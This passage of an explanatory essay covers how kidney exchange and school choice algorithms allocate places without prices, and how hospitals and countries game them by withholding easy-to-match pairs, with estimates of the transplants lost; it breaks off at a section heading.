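# Gaming and objective drift in allocation algorithms, from kidney exchange and school choice to AI

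## How algorithms allocate kidneys and school places without prices

An allocation algorithm is a fixed procedure that uses participants' reports and a set of rules to determine who gets what. Kidney exchange and school choice are two of the best-studied cases. A kidney exchange finds donors for patients whose own willing donor cannot give to them. A school choice system assigns children to public schools using lists their families submit. Both allocate something scarce without using money to decide who gets it. Much of the theory behind both comes from the same small group of economists, who began advising hospitals and school districts in the early 2000s.

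Two problems recur in the records of these systems. The first is gaming, in which people and institutions shape what they tell the algorithm to get a better result for themselves. The second is objective drift, in which a system can end up serving a goal that differs from its founders' purposes. When economists discuss gaming, they use the word "mechanism" for the algorithm together with the reports people and institutions submit to it and the incentives it creates. The same algorithm can produce good assignments when everyone reports honestly and poor ones when they don't.

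### Why there are no prices

Almost every country forbids payment for organs, and the United States has done so since the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 35,000 Americans a year were joining the waiting list for a deceased donor's kidney, while there were roughly 13,000 transplants a year from deceased donors and 5,500 from living ones. The paper cites an argument that paying living donors could clear the list, though it notes that bioethicists widely reject the idea. US law does explicitly allow patients to exchange donors, under the Charlie W. Norwood Living Organ Donation Act. *Market Design* (Ashlagi, 2018) describes kidney exchange as an attempt to organise a barter economy.

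Barter works only when each side has what the other wants. Prices remove this requirement, because a seller can take money from one person and spend it with another. Without prices, somebody has to gather the medical details of every patient and donor and search for combinations that work for all of them at once. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of patients, so the search requires a computer.

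Public schools charge no tuition, but where a child's address decides the school, families can choose only among schools near housing they can afford, as Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson (2022) point out in their survey, *School Choice*. Letting families apply outside their neighbourhood loosens that link, but more children will then want some schools than those schools can hold. New York City tried to manage this without central coordination. Students applied to up to five high schools, and each school made its own offers. In 2003, only about half of the applicants got an offer at first, while about a third of those who did held more than one. Roughly 30 percent of applicants ended up at a school they had not listed. A central algorithm removes this congestion by giving each student at most one seat.

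### Kidney exchange

Around 40 percent of living donors are medically incompatible with the person they want to help, according to *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025). Such a patient and donor are called an incompatible pair.

A donor's kidney can be incompatible with a patient because of blood type or tissue type. Blood may carry the antigen A, the antigen B, both or neither, which gives the types A, B, AB and O. A patient cannot take a kidney from a donor whose blood has an antigen the patient lacks, so an O donor can give to a patient of any blood type, but an O patient can take only from an O donor. Tissue type matters because some patients have antibodies against particular human leukocyte antigens (HLA), which are markers on the donor's tissue, and their immune systems will attack a kidney that carries any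 of those markers. Doctors measure this with a panel reactive antibody (PRA) score from 0 to 100, the percentage of a representative group of donors whom the patient's antibodies rule out. Patients with high scores are called highly sensitised. For a patient with a score of 98, only two donors in a hundred have compatible tissue, and they must also have a compatible blood type.

These rules make some pairs far easier to place than others. A type A patient can receive a type O donor's kidney, so most such pairs go straight to surgery, and the few that join an exchange do so because of a tissue-type clash. A type O patient with a type A donor always needs a different donor. The pool therefore fills with O patients who bring A donors and runs short of A patients who bring O donors. A pair with an O donor is usually easy to match, meaning that it can take part in exchanges with many others. Pairs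 with an O patient and an A donor, or with a highly sensitised patient, are typically hard to match.

In the simplest exchange, two pairs swap, and each donor gives to the other pair's patient. In a cycle of three or more pairs, each donor gives to the next pair's patient, and the last donor gives to the first pair's patient. Surgeons carry out all the operations in a cycle at the same time, because nobody can legally force a donor to donate, and a pair that gave first and got nothing back would have lost the one kidney it had to trade. Simultaneous surgery is hard to schedule, and a single illness can cancel the whole cycle, so most programmes limit cycles to three pairs.

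A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who offers a kidney to a stranger and asks for nothing back. That donor gives to the patient of an incompatible pair, the pair's own donor gives to the next patient, and so on, until the last donor gives to someone on the ordinary waiting list or waits to start a new segment later. Each pair's patient receives a kidney before the pair's donor gives one, so the operations can be months apart. If a donor backs out, the chain stops, but no pair has given a kidney without receiving one. Ashlagi records chains of 30 and 35 transplants in 2012 and 2014, though the typical American chain has four or five. Agarwal and colleagues attribute about 90 percent of exchange transplants to chains.

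At regular intervals a programme holds a matching run. Software first works out which donors could give to which patients and draws the result as a compatibility graph, with a point for each pair or altruistic donor and an arrow from one point to another wherever the first point's donor could give to the second point's patient. The clearing step then chooses which cycles and chains will go ahead. No pair can be in two exchanges at once, as each donor has only one kidney to give. In symbols, let E be the collection of all permitted cycles and chains, let w(e) be the total weight of the transplants in exchange e, and let x(e) equal 1 if the programme selects e and 0 if it does not. The clearing step is then:

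maximise Σ w(e)·x(e) over all e in E, such that for every pair or altruistic donor i, the sum of x(e) over the exchanges containing i is at most 1.

The quantity to the left of "such that" is the objective function, which the algorithm is written to maximise. If every transplant has a weight of 1, this equals the number of transplants. Unequal weights make some transplants count for more than others.

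An invented example shows how weights can change who receives a kidney. Suppose that pair P, whose patient is highly sensitised, can swap only with pair Q, and that Q could instead join a three-way cycle with R and S. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the algorithm chooses the cycle because it produces three transplants rather than two, and P's patient keeps waiting. If the operator raises the weight of a transplant for P's patient to 3, the swap scores 3 + 1 = 4 and the cycle still scores 3, so the patients in P and Q receive kidneys while those in R and S wait. Ashlagi reports the same trade-off in simulations with real exchange data, where giving highly sensitised patients higher priority raised their match rate but left fewer matches for other pairs.

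When a programme allows only two-way swaps, a fast method always finds the largest set of transplants. Once it allows cycles of three but none longer, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on every large case. Programmes therefore use integer programming software, which works well enough in practice. Many also rank their goals instead of combining them into one score. Barkel and colleagues describe the Spanish programme, which first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It breaks ties by choosing the solution with the most separate exchanges, which keeps them short, then the one with the most fallback options in case a transplant cannot go ahead, and finally by the weights.

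NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs Britain's national scheme, tells patients that it uses a program each quarter to work out "the best number and combination of potential transplants". What counts as "best" depends on choices about goals and weights. The scheme allows two-way and three-way swaps and chains of up to three transplants, according to the charity Kidney Care UK's *What is living kidney donation?* Further laboratory tests or illness can rule out a selected transplant. Between 2019 and 2023, about 69 percent of selected transplants in the UK went on to surgery, according to Barkel and colleagues.

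### School choice

In *School Choice* (2003), Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez were the first to treat school assignment as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who hold private information. In their framework, an assignment algorithm requires the number of seats at each school, each family's ranking of the schools, and each school's ordering of its applicants.

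Applicants rank schools on a form, and this ranking is the only input to the algorithm that officials cannot check. Most districts limit how many choices an applicant can rank. Boston used to allow five schools, and New York allows twelve programmes.

A school's applicants are usually ranked by priorities that the district sets. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes the Boston rules of the time. Children already at a school or at one that fed into it came first, followed by children who had a sibling there and also lived within walking distance. After them came other siblings, then other children within walking distance, then everyone else in the zone. At most schools, half of the seats were filled without regard to walking distance. Categories like these leave hundreds of children tied, so the district gives each child a random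 lottery number to break ties. Selective schools may use exam scores instead, as eight high schools in New York do.

### Deferred acceptance, the Boston mechanism and top trading cycles

Different algorithms can assign students to schools differently, even when they use the same preference lists and priorities. Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson show this with an example of three students and three schools with one seat each.

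| Student | Ranking, best first | School | Priority order, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birch, Ash, Cedar | Ash | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Birch | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Cedar | 2, 1, 3 |

In deferred acceptance, every student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and each school again holds the highest-priority students from among its new applicants and those it was already holding. The process repeats, and places become final only when a round passes with no rejections.

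In the example, student 1 applies to Birch, and students 2 and 3 both apply to Ash. Ash holds student 3 and rejects student 2. Student 2 then applies to Birch, which drops student 1 because student 2 has higher priority there. Student 1 applies to Ash and displaces student 3. Student 3 applies to Birch, is rejected, and ends up at Cedar. The final assignment is student 1 at Ash, student 2 at Birch and student 3 at Cedar.

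The Boston mechanism, also known as immediate acceptance, starts with the same applications but makes every acceptance final as soon as it is made. In the first round, each school gives its seats to students who ranked it first, in priority order. In the second round, schools with seats left consider students who ranked them second, and so on. Here, student 1 takes Birch and student 3 takes Ash in the first round. Student 2 has the highest priority at Birch, but its seat is already taken, so student 2 gets Cedar. Student 2 would have gotten the Birch seat by ranking Birch first.

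Top trading cycles lets students trade their priorities. Each student points to their favourite school that still has seats, and each of those schools points to the remaining student with the highest priority there. These links always form at least one circle. Every student in the circle gets a seat at the school they point to and leaves, and the procedure repeats with the remaining students and seats. In the example, 1 points to Birch, Birch points to 2, 2 points to Ash, and Ash points to 1. Students 1 and 2 in effect swap priorities and both get their first choice, while student 3 is left with Cedar. *Kidney Exchange* (Roth, Sonmez and Unver, 2003), the first detailed proposal for a kidney exchange mechanism, adapted the same idea, with patients trading donors instead of priorities.

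Three properties help compare these results. An assignment is stable if no student misses out on a preferred school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. It is Pareto efficient if no change could make one student better off without making another worse off. Strategy-proofness is a property of the mechanism rather than of any single assignment, and it means that no participant can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Formally, let φᵢ(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ) be the school student i gets by submitting the list Pᵢ when everyone else submits P₋ᵢ. If Pᵢ is the student's true ranking, then φᵢ(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ) must be at least as good for i as φᵢ(P′ᵢ, P₋ᵢ), for every false list P′ᵢ and every P₋ᵢ.

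| Algorithm | Stable | Pareto efficient for students | Strategy-proof for students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Boston mechanism | Not always | Yes, judged by the submitted lists | No |
| Top trading cycles | Not always | Yes | Yes |

The example illustrates each "no" and "not always". Deferred acceptance sends student 1 to Ash and student 2 to Birch, although both would prefer to swap and the swap would not hurt student 3. Top trading cycles makes that swap, but student 3 can then object that student 2 has a seat at Ash despite having lower priority there. No algorithm can avoid this conflict here, because the only stable assignment is inefficient. Deferred acceptance does guarantee that every student does at least as well as under any other stable assignment. Under the Boston mechanism, student 2 gets a worse result by ranking schools honestly than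 by misreporting. Its assignments are also efficient only according to the submitted lists, which may be false.

Deferred acceptance avoids that problem because a student loses nothing by trying for an unlikely school first. If that school rejects the student, the next school on the list considers the student as if it had been listed first. Top trading cycles avoids the problem because the trades open to a student stay open until the student is assigned a place. Both guarantees cover only students and assume that they can list as many schools as they like. If schools can also misreport their rankings, no mechanism is both stable and strategy-proof for everyone.

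Suppose Ash places student 3 above student 2 only because of a lottery number. Student 3 then has no real claim over 2. Letting 1 and 2 trade would break no one's priority, but deferred acceptance still rules it out. How the district draws the numbers also matters. Abdulkadiroğlu and Andersson cite simulations with the lists of 78,728 New York eighth-graders. A single lottery number for all schools put 32,105 students in their first choice on average and left 5,613 without a place. A separate draw at each school put 2,256 fewer in their first choice but left fewer without a place, 5,427, so neither method is better for everyone.

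Boston's School Committee voted in July 2005 to replace the Boston mechanism with deferred acceptance, after also considering top trading cycles. English law now forbids the Boston mechanism, though several countries still use versions of it. Large American districts now usually choose deferred acceptance. New Orleans tried top trading cycles in 2012 but soon dropped it. Brookings' *The opportunities and risks of K-12 student placement algorithms* presents this as a case where the most efficient algorithm was not the easiest for parents to understand.

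### Strategic participants, unstated values and objective drift

A strategic participant is a person, hospital, school or software agent that chooses what to report or do to get a better result from the mechanism. Who counts as one depends on the rules. In Boston only families were strategic, because the central administration, not the schools, set the priorities. In New York some schools ranked applicants themselves, so they could be strategic too. In kidney exchange, Agarwal and colleagues identify hospitals rather than patients as the key decision makers, since hospitals steer patients and donors towards an exchange or away from it.

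An unstated value is a purpose that people expect an allocation system to serve but that appears in neither its objective function nor its constraints. For instance, a district might want socially mixed schools but assign places with an algorithm that uses only rankings, siblings and distance. Officials could not tell from the output that the purpose was missing.

Objective drift is a growing gap between what a system in effect optimizes for and the purposes it was set up to serve. People use "drift" for at least three different things, and each requires different evidence.

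Sometimes an algorithm's rules omit part of its purpose from the start. A kidney exchange that counts only transplants may pass over the same hard-to-match patients in run after run, as Barkel and colleagues note. Most people would expect a fair programme to give these patients a chance. Because the gap was there from the first day, it is not strictly drift, but it affects more people over time. Finding such a gap requires comparing the rules with a list of what the system is for, and often no such list exists. Brookings recommends that school districts write one as a public statement of values.

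Sometimes the operator changes the weights. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets transplant policy in the United States, has a pilot kidney exchange. OPTN (2019) announced a new table of priority points for it, with points for blood type and a sliding scale for sensitisation, because the old table did not fully reflect how hard some pairs are to match. When the new points took effect, UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated* described them to hospital staff as "behind-the-scenes". Users would have seen the same screens while the software ranked the possible exchanges differently. This change was meant to bring the objective closer to the programme's purpose, so new weights are not always drift, but they can also move the objective away from that purpose. In school choice, Brookings observes, relatively wealthy parents have pressed for priority for children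 who live near a school, at the expense of poorer children elsewhere. Anyone who has the old and new rules can at least detect such changes by comparing them.

Sometimes participants change their behaviour while the rule stays the same. Ashlagi describes hospitals that match their easy pairs internally and enrol only the ones they cannot match, which leaves few possible exchanges in the shared pool. The clearing step still finds the highest weighted count available, but that count is lower. A similar loop runs more slowly in school systems, where one year's placements change the schools, and those changes affect what families ask for the next year. To detect either effect, an auditor would need to examine who joins and what they report, because the code stays the same from year to year.

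## How hospitals keep easy-to-match pairs out of kidney exchanges

The first kidney exchange in the United States took place in 2000 at Rhode Island Hospital, between two of the hospital's own incompatible pairs. There was no shared pool at the time, so the hospital gave up nothing by arranging the swap itself. Once hospitals began pooling their pairs, each had to decide which pairs to send to the pool and which to match internally.

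Patients rarely decide whether to enrol in a kidney exchange. Ashlagi and Roth (2013) write in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* that early designers paid close attention to what patients and their surgeons would reveal. Laboratories now run and report blood tests in a more standard way, which leaves less room for misreporting, but the director of the transplant centre still chooses which pairs to enrol. A referee asked why patients couldn't register themselves, perhaps through their dialysis centres. Ashlagi and Roth answered that patients get most of their advice from surgeons at the hospital, and that bypassing those surgeons would be difficult and not obviously desirable. Dialysis centres are also unlikely to help, because they lose revenue with each transplant.

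Economists call participation "individually rational" for a hospital if the exchange matches at least as many of its patients as the hospital could match alone. An exchange that maximises the total number of transplants can't guarantee this. Suppose a hospital has two pairs that could swap with each other. The largest set of transplants across all hospitals might include only one of these pairs, so the hospital would get one transplant instead of two. By 2013 some hospitals were holding pairs back. Mike Rees, who directed the Alliance for Paired Donation (APD), a large American exchange, wrote to Ashlagi and Roth that "competing matches at home centers is becoming a real problem".

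### What each pair adds to the pool

The harm depends on which pairs hospitals keep out. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver worked out the value of different pairs in a 2007 model, which Agarwal and colleagues simplify to two blood types, O and A. The patient's type comes first, so an A–O pair has a type A patient and a type O donor, and q(A–O) is the number of such pairs in the pool. The model assumes a pool so large that tissue type no longer prevents pairs with suitable blood types from finding partners. It also assumes fewer A–O pairs than O–A pairs, as in real pools.

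The largest possible number of transplants follows from a count of each type of patient. Type O patients can take only type O kidneys, and only A–O and O–O pairs bring type O donors, so at most q(A–O) + q(O–O) type O patients can get a transplant. The number of type A patients who get one can't exceed the number in the pool, which is q(A–O) + q(A–A). Adding these two limits gives:

f(q) = 2·q(A–O) + q(A–A) + q(O–O) + 0·q(O–A)

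The exchange can reach this total by matching A–A pairs with each other, O–O pairs with each other, and each A–O pair with an O–A pair. The remaining O–A pairs wait.

Each coefficient is a marginal product, the number of extra transplants the exchange can perform when one more pair of that kind joins. An A–O pair adds two, one for its own patient and one for an O–A patient who would otherwise go without. An A–A or O–O pair adds one. An O–A pair adds none, because although its patient may well receive a kidney, they would only be taking the place of another O–A patient.

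In an invented pool with 10 A–O pairs, 30 O–A pairs, 6 A–A pairs and 8 O–O pairs, the formula gives 20 + 6 + 8 = 34 transplants and leaves 20 O–A pairs unmatched. Adding one A–O pair would raise the total to 36, but adding one O–A pair would not change it.

A hospital with two A–O pairs that can swap with each other can get both of its patients kidneys by swapping them internally. If it submits the pairs to the largest American exchange instead, each has about a 0.8 chance of a match, so the hospital can expect only 1.6 transplants for its own patients. Its patients therefore do better if it keeps the pairs. But in the model, the two pairs would have allowed the exchange to perform four transplants, so the internal swap leaves two patients elsewhere without kidneys.

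Four is too high for a real exchange, because laboratory tests and refusals cancel many proposed transplants. Agarwal and colleagues estimated more realistic marginal products by simulating the operations of the National Kidney Registry (NKR), the largest American exchange. Their figures for three kinds of submission show how much a hospital's reward can differ from what it contributes.

| What the hospital submits | Extra transplants for the exchange | Chance of a match |
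|---|---|---|
| Altruistic type O donor | 1.74 | 0.93 |
| Easy pair, such as A–O, with low sensitisation | 1.34 | 0.80 |
| Hard pair, such as O–A, with low sensitisation | about 0.05 | about 0.36 |

On these estimates, the hospital's two easy pairs would add about 2.7 transplants to the exchange rather than four, so the system loses about 0.7 of a transplant when the hospital swaps them internally. The hospital's incentive to withhold them is unchanged, because it still gets 2 transplants by swapping them internally and can expect only 1.6 by submitting them. Hard pairs have the opposite problem, because a hospital gains a fair chance of a transplant by submitting one even though the exchange as a whole gains almost nothing. Reward schemes based on marginal products are meant to correct both problems.

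### What American transplant records show

To find out how often hospitals do this, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know who had arranged each exchange. The national transplant records covered every kidney transplant from January 2008 to early December 2014 and showed which ones were part of an exchange, but not who had arranged it. They therefore obtained separate records from the NKR, the APD and UNOS's pilot programme. Because all the records were anonymous, the researchers matched transplants across the files by blood type, sex, tissue markers, date and place, and found a match for about 94 percent of the three platforms' transplants.

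In this period, 62 percent of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital and outside the three platforms. More than 100 hospitals performed exchanges outside the platforms. Most transplants that the platforms arranged involved more than one hospital, even though the platforms had no general rule favouring such exchanges. When software searches for the largest number of transplants, the best partner for a pair is often at another hospital.

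That 62 percent doesn't measure waste, because two A–A pairs that swap within their own hospital produce two transplants, the same number they would have added to the pool under the simple model. The clearer sign of a problem is a type O kidney going to a patient of another blood type, since type O patients can use only type O kidneys. This happened with 6.5 percent of type O donors in NKR transplants and 22.8 percent of those in internal exchanges outside the platforms. The rates for the other two platforms were between these figures, much closer to the NKR's.

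Giving a type O kidney to a type A patient can be medically reasonable if the patient is highly sensitised, because such a patient may be compatible with almost no other donor. About half of the NKR's transplants of this kind went to highly sensitised patients, but almost none of the internal ones did. Internal exchanges also served easier-to-match patients overall. Only 5.1 percent of their recipients had a PRA score above 90, compared with 16.4 percent at the NKR.

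Hospitals might also match pairs internally to get better kidneys or faster surgery. But donors' age, weight and height were similar in internal and platform exchanges, as was the number of tissue mismatches. Patients who went through a platform had typically spent about two months longer on dialysis, on top of an average of roughly 32 months. Some of that difference is probably because they were harder to match. Still, two more months of dialysis would matter to a patient whose hospital could operate now.

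A hospital can run its own exchange for the benefit of hard-to-match patients. *Increasing Kidney-Exchange Options Within the Existing Living Donor Pool With CIAT* describes a five-year pilot at one Dutch centre that combined exchange with altruistic donation and transplants across blood-type or tissue barriers, and gave hard-to-match patients priority. The paper reports that the pilot produced more transplants than the national exchange did for the same group of patients. The centre had more kinds of transplant to work with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching locally. But the pilot shows that the damage in the American records comes from how hospitals used their type O donors, and that matching within one hospital doesn't have to cause it.

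### Estimating the lost transplants

Agarwal and colleagues give two very different estimates of the loss. The simpler one is based only on the surplus of type O donors in internal exchanges, where 49.9 percent of donors but only 40.2 percent of recipients were type O. At the NKR the two shares were almost equal. If each misdirected type O kidney deprived one other patient of a transplant, using these donors as efficiently as the NKR did would have produced about 250 more transplants over the whole period, or around 36 a year.

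The larger estimate also covers patients who never found a match because their hospital's pool was too small. To produce it, the researchers simulated the NKR day by day. Pairs and donors arrived at the rates in its records, the software proposed exchanges, some proposals failed, and some patients left without a transplant. The researchers had no detailed record of why proposals failed, so they chose the failure rates and delays that best reproduced the actual results. The best fit had two stages of review, each lasting two weeks and eliminating a fifth of the proposed transplants.

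They ran the simulation with more or fewer arrivals to see how productivity depends on size. At its actual size, the NKR produced 0.51 transplants for every donor who joined. Halving its size lowered this to 0.46, and doubling its size raised the figure only to about 0.55, so two or three national platforms could coexist without losing much. Hospitals were far too small to do as well. The researchers estimated each hospital's number of donors from its internal transplants. The median was nine donors a year, which would yield 0.16 transplants per donor. San Antonio's Methodist Hospital, the largest single-hospital programme, had an estimated 109 donors a year and reached 0.42.

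The median hospital's nine donors, at 0.16 transplants each, produce about 1.4 transplants a year. At the NKR's rate, they would produce about 4.6. Across all hospitals, such gaps add up to a loss of 500 transplants a year, compared with the roughly 800 exchange transplants that took place.

This calculation assumes that hospitals have the same mix of patients and donors as the NKR and match them equally well. Changing the assumed mix moved the total between 432 and 645. The researchers then left out most hospitals that used the NKR, since their internal exchanges may not have been isolated from the wider pool. They chose 240 a year as a conservative estimate. Fixing the market would therefore increase exchange transplants by an estimated 30 to 63 percent.

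Even the lower figure is more than six times the 36 a year that come directly from the blood-type data. The gap between the two depends on the simulation, but the basic reason for it is plausible, since a hospital with a handful of pairs will often find no match among them. Some hospitals may also have been less efficient than the simulation assumed. Methodist at first sorted its pairs with a Microsoft Access database, and adopted software written by Ashlagi in 2013. Single hospitals can now buy such tools. *Innovative strategies in kidney paired donation* describes a centre that used commercial matching software in 2024 and believes its exchange volume that year was among the highest of any single centre in the world.

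Large hospitals match pairs more efficiently than small ones, but they perform so many exchanges that the largest quarter of hospitals accounted for about half of the loss. Nearly half of the loss came from hospitals that didn't use the National Kidney Registry (NKR) at all, and about a quarter came from hospitals that used none of the three platforms.

### Costs as a reason to stay out

Small hospitals were the least likely to join a national exchange, even though they have the fewest chances to arrange a swap at home. Among hospitals that performed any exchanges, only about 30 percent of those with around 50 kidney transplants a year used the NKR, compared with about 80 percent of those with around 250. If hospitals cared only about getting their own patients transplanted, small hospitals should have been the keenest to join. Among the hospitals that had joined, the large ones did fit this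 theory, since they arranged a greater share of their exchanges elsewhere.

Agarwal and colleagues take the absence of small hospitals as a sign that costs matter. The NKR charged about $10,000 a year plus about $4,000 per transplant, and hospitals also paid for extra tests and staff time. A hospital received between $100,000 and $160,000 per transplant, but its profit was probably much smaller. Most of the benefit goes to the patient, who lives longer and better, and to the insurer, which no longer pays for dialysis. The paper cites an estimate of $1.1 million for the total value of a transplant.

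The researchers give a hypothetical example in which submitting a pair costs a hospital $10,000 and the hospital values a transplant at $50,000. Each submission then costs the equivalent of 0.2 transplants, so the chance of a match would have to be 20 percentage points higher to make up for it. For the hospital with two A–O pairs, the expected 1.6 transplants from submitting would be worth only 1.2 after costs. If the hospital valued a transplant at the full $1.1 million, each submission would cost the equivalent of less than one hundredth of a transplant.

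Money doesn't fully explain how much hospitals use the National Kidney Registry (NKR) either. The five hospitals that performed more than 300 kidney transplants a year differed widely. Jackson Memorial in Miami didn't use the NKR, and UC Davis hardly did. UCSF arranged between 50 and 60 percent of its exchanges through it, while UCLA and the University of Wisconsin arranged more than 75 percent. Staff at Cornell, another large centre that relied heavily on the NKR, said a primary reason for taking part was the importance of contributing to a national exchange.

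Ashlagi and Roth also give practical reasons why hospitals don't enter pairs in exchanges. Exchanges have required different medical data, and not every hospital collects all of it. Registration takes paperwork, and a hospital may struggle to recover the cost of testing a donor whose kidney goes to a patient elsewhere. A missing pair is therefore weak evidence of gaming on its own. The evidence is much clearer when a hospital submits its hard-to-match pairs and matches its easy ones internally, because it has already done the work of joining.

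### Hard-to-match patients in the largest pool

If hospitals withhold easy-to-match pairs, a national pool should be short of them, and the NKR's pool did look that way. Between 2012 and 2014, only 13.8 percent of the pairs that hospitals registered there were A–O pairs, which are easy to match. Among patients in pairs, 58.6 percent were type O, compared with only 31.9 percent of donors.

Some of this imbalance would exist even if every hospital submitted every pair, because few type O donors need an exchange, as *A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs* points out. Agarwal and colleagues had no records of every pair each hospital had, so they couldn't directly test whether hospitals sent the harder-to-match ones. The misdirected type O kidneys are better evidence of withholding than the make-up of the pool.

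A related worry is that the pool becomes harder to match over time, as easy pairs match and leave while hard ones stay. *Temporal changes in the composition of a large multicenter kidney exchange clearinghouse* examined NKR registrations from January 2012 to June 2016 and found that new arrivals stayed about equally hard to match. Of these patients, 59 percent were type O and 38 percent had a PRA score of at least 97. The data show no sign that hospitals were becoming more selective, though they may have been selective all along.

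Type O patients did not accumulate in the pool, which the study attributes to a growing number of altruistic type O donors. The most sensitised patients, those with scores of 97 or more, grew from 33 percent of the pool in 2012 to 43 percent in 2014, then fell to 17 percent by June 2016. Part of the fall came from a new national system for allocating deceased donors' kidneys, which took effect in December 2014. Among these patients, 8 percent of those who registered in 2012 received a deceased donor's kidney, compared with 17 percent of those who registered in 2015. The group of hard-to-match patients in an exchange can therefore shrink because another programme has treated them, but the study still found highly sensitised patients hard to match.

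More recently, the NKR has found another source of type O donors in compatible pairs, where the patient could take their own donor's kidney but joins an exchange anyway, often to find a better match. The National Kidney Registry (2024) credits these pairs with cutting the median wait for type O patients from 3.4 months to 2.5. Shikha Mehta, a transplant physician at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told UAB News (2026) that altruistic type O donors also help prevent a backlog. According to Mehta, type O patients are still 67 percent less likely to find a match than type A patients, and patients with scores above 80 are 83 percent less likely than those with a score of zero.

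Altruistic donors can bypass the shared pool too. *Novel Allocation Strategies Can Boost Kidney Exchange Programs* found that in one country's national programme, 143 of 166 such donors between 2018 and 2023 gave a kidney at their local centre instead of taking part in the exchange, where each could have started a chain of transplants. The study doesn't give their reasons, and some may have preferred to donate close to home.

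### How much exchange runs through national platforms today

Kidney exchange in the United States has grown considerably since the period Agarwal and colleagues studied. Lentine, Smith and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, count 6,419 transplants from living donors in 2024. About 1,500 of these (23.4 percent) came through exchanges, nearly double the 800 of a decade earlier. The report doesn't break down exchange transplants by platform.

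The National Kidney Registry's (NKR's) own totals don't show its share of kidney exchanges. The NKR says it facilitated 1,744 transplants in 2024, more than the national count of exchange transplants, but its total also includes other arrangements. Among these are vouchers, where a donor gives now so that a chosen person can receive a kidney later, and direct donations in which the kidney travels between hospitals. UAB News puts the NKR's share of all American living-donor transplants in 2025 at 28 to 29 percent, but those also include transplants made outside exchanges.

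Counting only exchanges, the NKR's share was 33.1 percent in 2014. A comparison of transplant failure rates by the National Kidney Registry (2021) included 2,978 of its own exchange transplants and 6,127 from elsewhere, so its share was again about a third. That sample includes transplants old enough to have seven-year results, so it can't establish the share today. Updating the 62 percent figure would require merging the platforms' records with the national ones again.

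Hospitals' participation in kidney exchange remains uneven. Garg, Thiessen and colleagues found in *Temporal trends in kidney paired donation in the United States* that exchange accounted for one in five living-donor transplants in 2021, but 40 percent of transplant programmes performed no exchange transplants that year. *A Decennial Summary of the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* reports that 124 of the 215 active kidney programmes entered at least one pair in the federal pilot over its first ten years, and that the pilot gained an average of 249 patients a year. The University of Alabama at Birmingham averages more than 300 kidney transplants a year but performed its first National Kidney Registry cases only in February 2026.

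The national platform still seems especially important for hard-to-match patients. According to the National Kidney Registry's *Outcomes Report* (2025), the registry facilitates about half of the country's living-donor transplants for patients with scores above 80. These patients have the most to lose if hospitals match easy pairs internally.

### Withholding by countries and by patients

Countries that merge their exchanges face the same problem as hospitals. Colley, Manlove and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity and Manipulation of International Kidney Exchange Programmes with Country-Specific Parameters*, give an example in which two countries, H and J, have two pairs each. H's pairs can swap with each other, or one of them can join both of J's pairs in a three-way cycle. Maximising transplants across the merged pool means choosing the cycle, which gives one transplant to H and two to J.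 If H matched its own pairs first, it would get two and J would get none.

Besides withholding its pairs, H could misstate its logistics. International programmes may let each country limit how many consecutive transplants in a cycle take place within its borders, since operating rooms and surgical teams are scarce. If H declares a limit of zero, it rules itself out of every international cycle and gets its two transplants at home. Other countries would struggle to tell a false limit from a real one. National limits on cycle length are harder to misreport because they are usually public.

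Italy, Portugal and Spain avoid part of the problem by each running their national matching first and then pooling whoever is left, while the Nordic countries in Scandiatransplant's programme merge their pools from the start. Colley and colleagues designed a procedure that also removes the incentive to misstate limits. It finds the best national exchanges, then works through possible international ones in random order. In simulations it produced 84 percent more transplants than countries achieved separately, but only 72 percent as many as a merged pool with honest reports. Colley and colleagues don't document any country gaming its limits. Existing international programmes generally allow only short cycles, so such limits matter little for now but would matter more in a larger European programme.

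Patients could act strategically again if exchanges start to use more than one donor per patient. A patient may have, say, a sister and a husband who are both willing to donate. Current programmes may let the patient list both, but only one of them gives a kidney. Listing both improves the patient's chances without requiring the family to give an extra kidney, and under the priority rules that economists have studied for two-way swaps, patients have no reason to hide the second donor.

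*Kidney Exchange with Dual Donors* (Caragiannis, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) studies a design in which a patient with two willing donors has both donate. One donor joins a swap that gets the patient a kidney, and the other starts a chain for somebody else. In simulations where a fifth of patients brought two donors, this design served 58 to 60 percent of patients, compared with slightly over 50 percent when only one donor per patient could give.

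If one donor is enough to secure a patient's match, a second donor's operation doesn't help that patient. Suppose patients 1 and 2 can swap donors. Patient 1 also has a second donor who could give to patient 3, and patient 2 has one who could give to patient 4. If all the donors are listed, four patients receive kidneys. If patient 1 hides the second donor, patient 1 still gets a kidney and a member of the family avoids surgery, but patient 3 goes without. If patient 2 does the same, only patients 1 and 2 receive kidneys. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can remove the incentive to hide donors and still guarantee more than half of the achievable transplants. Their result concerns a proposed design, and they have no data on how real families would behave, though some would surely volunteer both donors anyway.

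## Rewarding hospitals for the pairs they contribute

The people who run a kidney exchange want to arrange as many transplants as possible and to ensure that each hospital does best by submitting all its pairs. No mechanism can always achieve both. Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proved this in unpublished notes from 2007, using an example with two hospitals and seven pairs. Ashlagi and Roth later used the same example to work out how far any remedy must fall short of these goals.

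### Two hospitals and seven pairs

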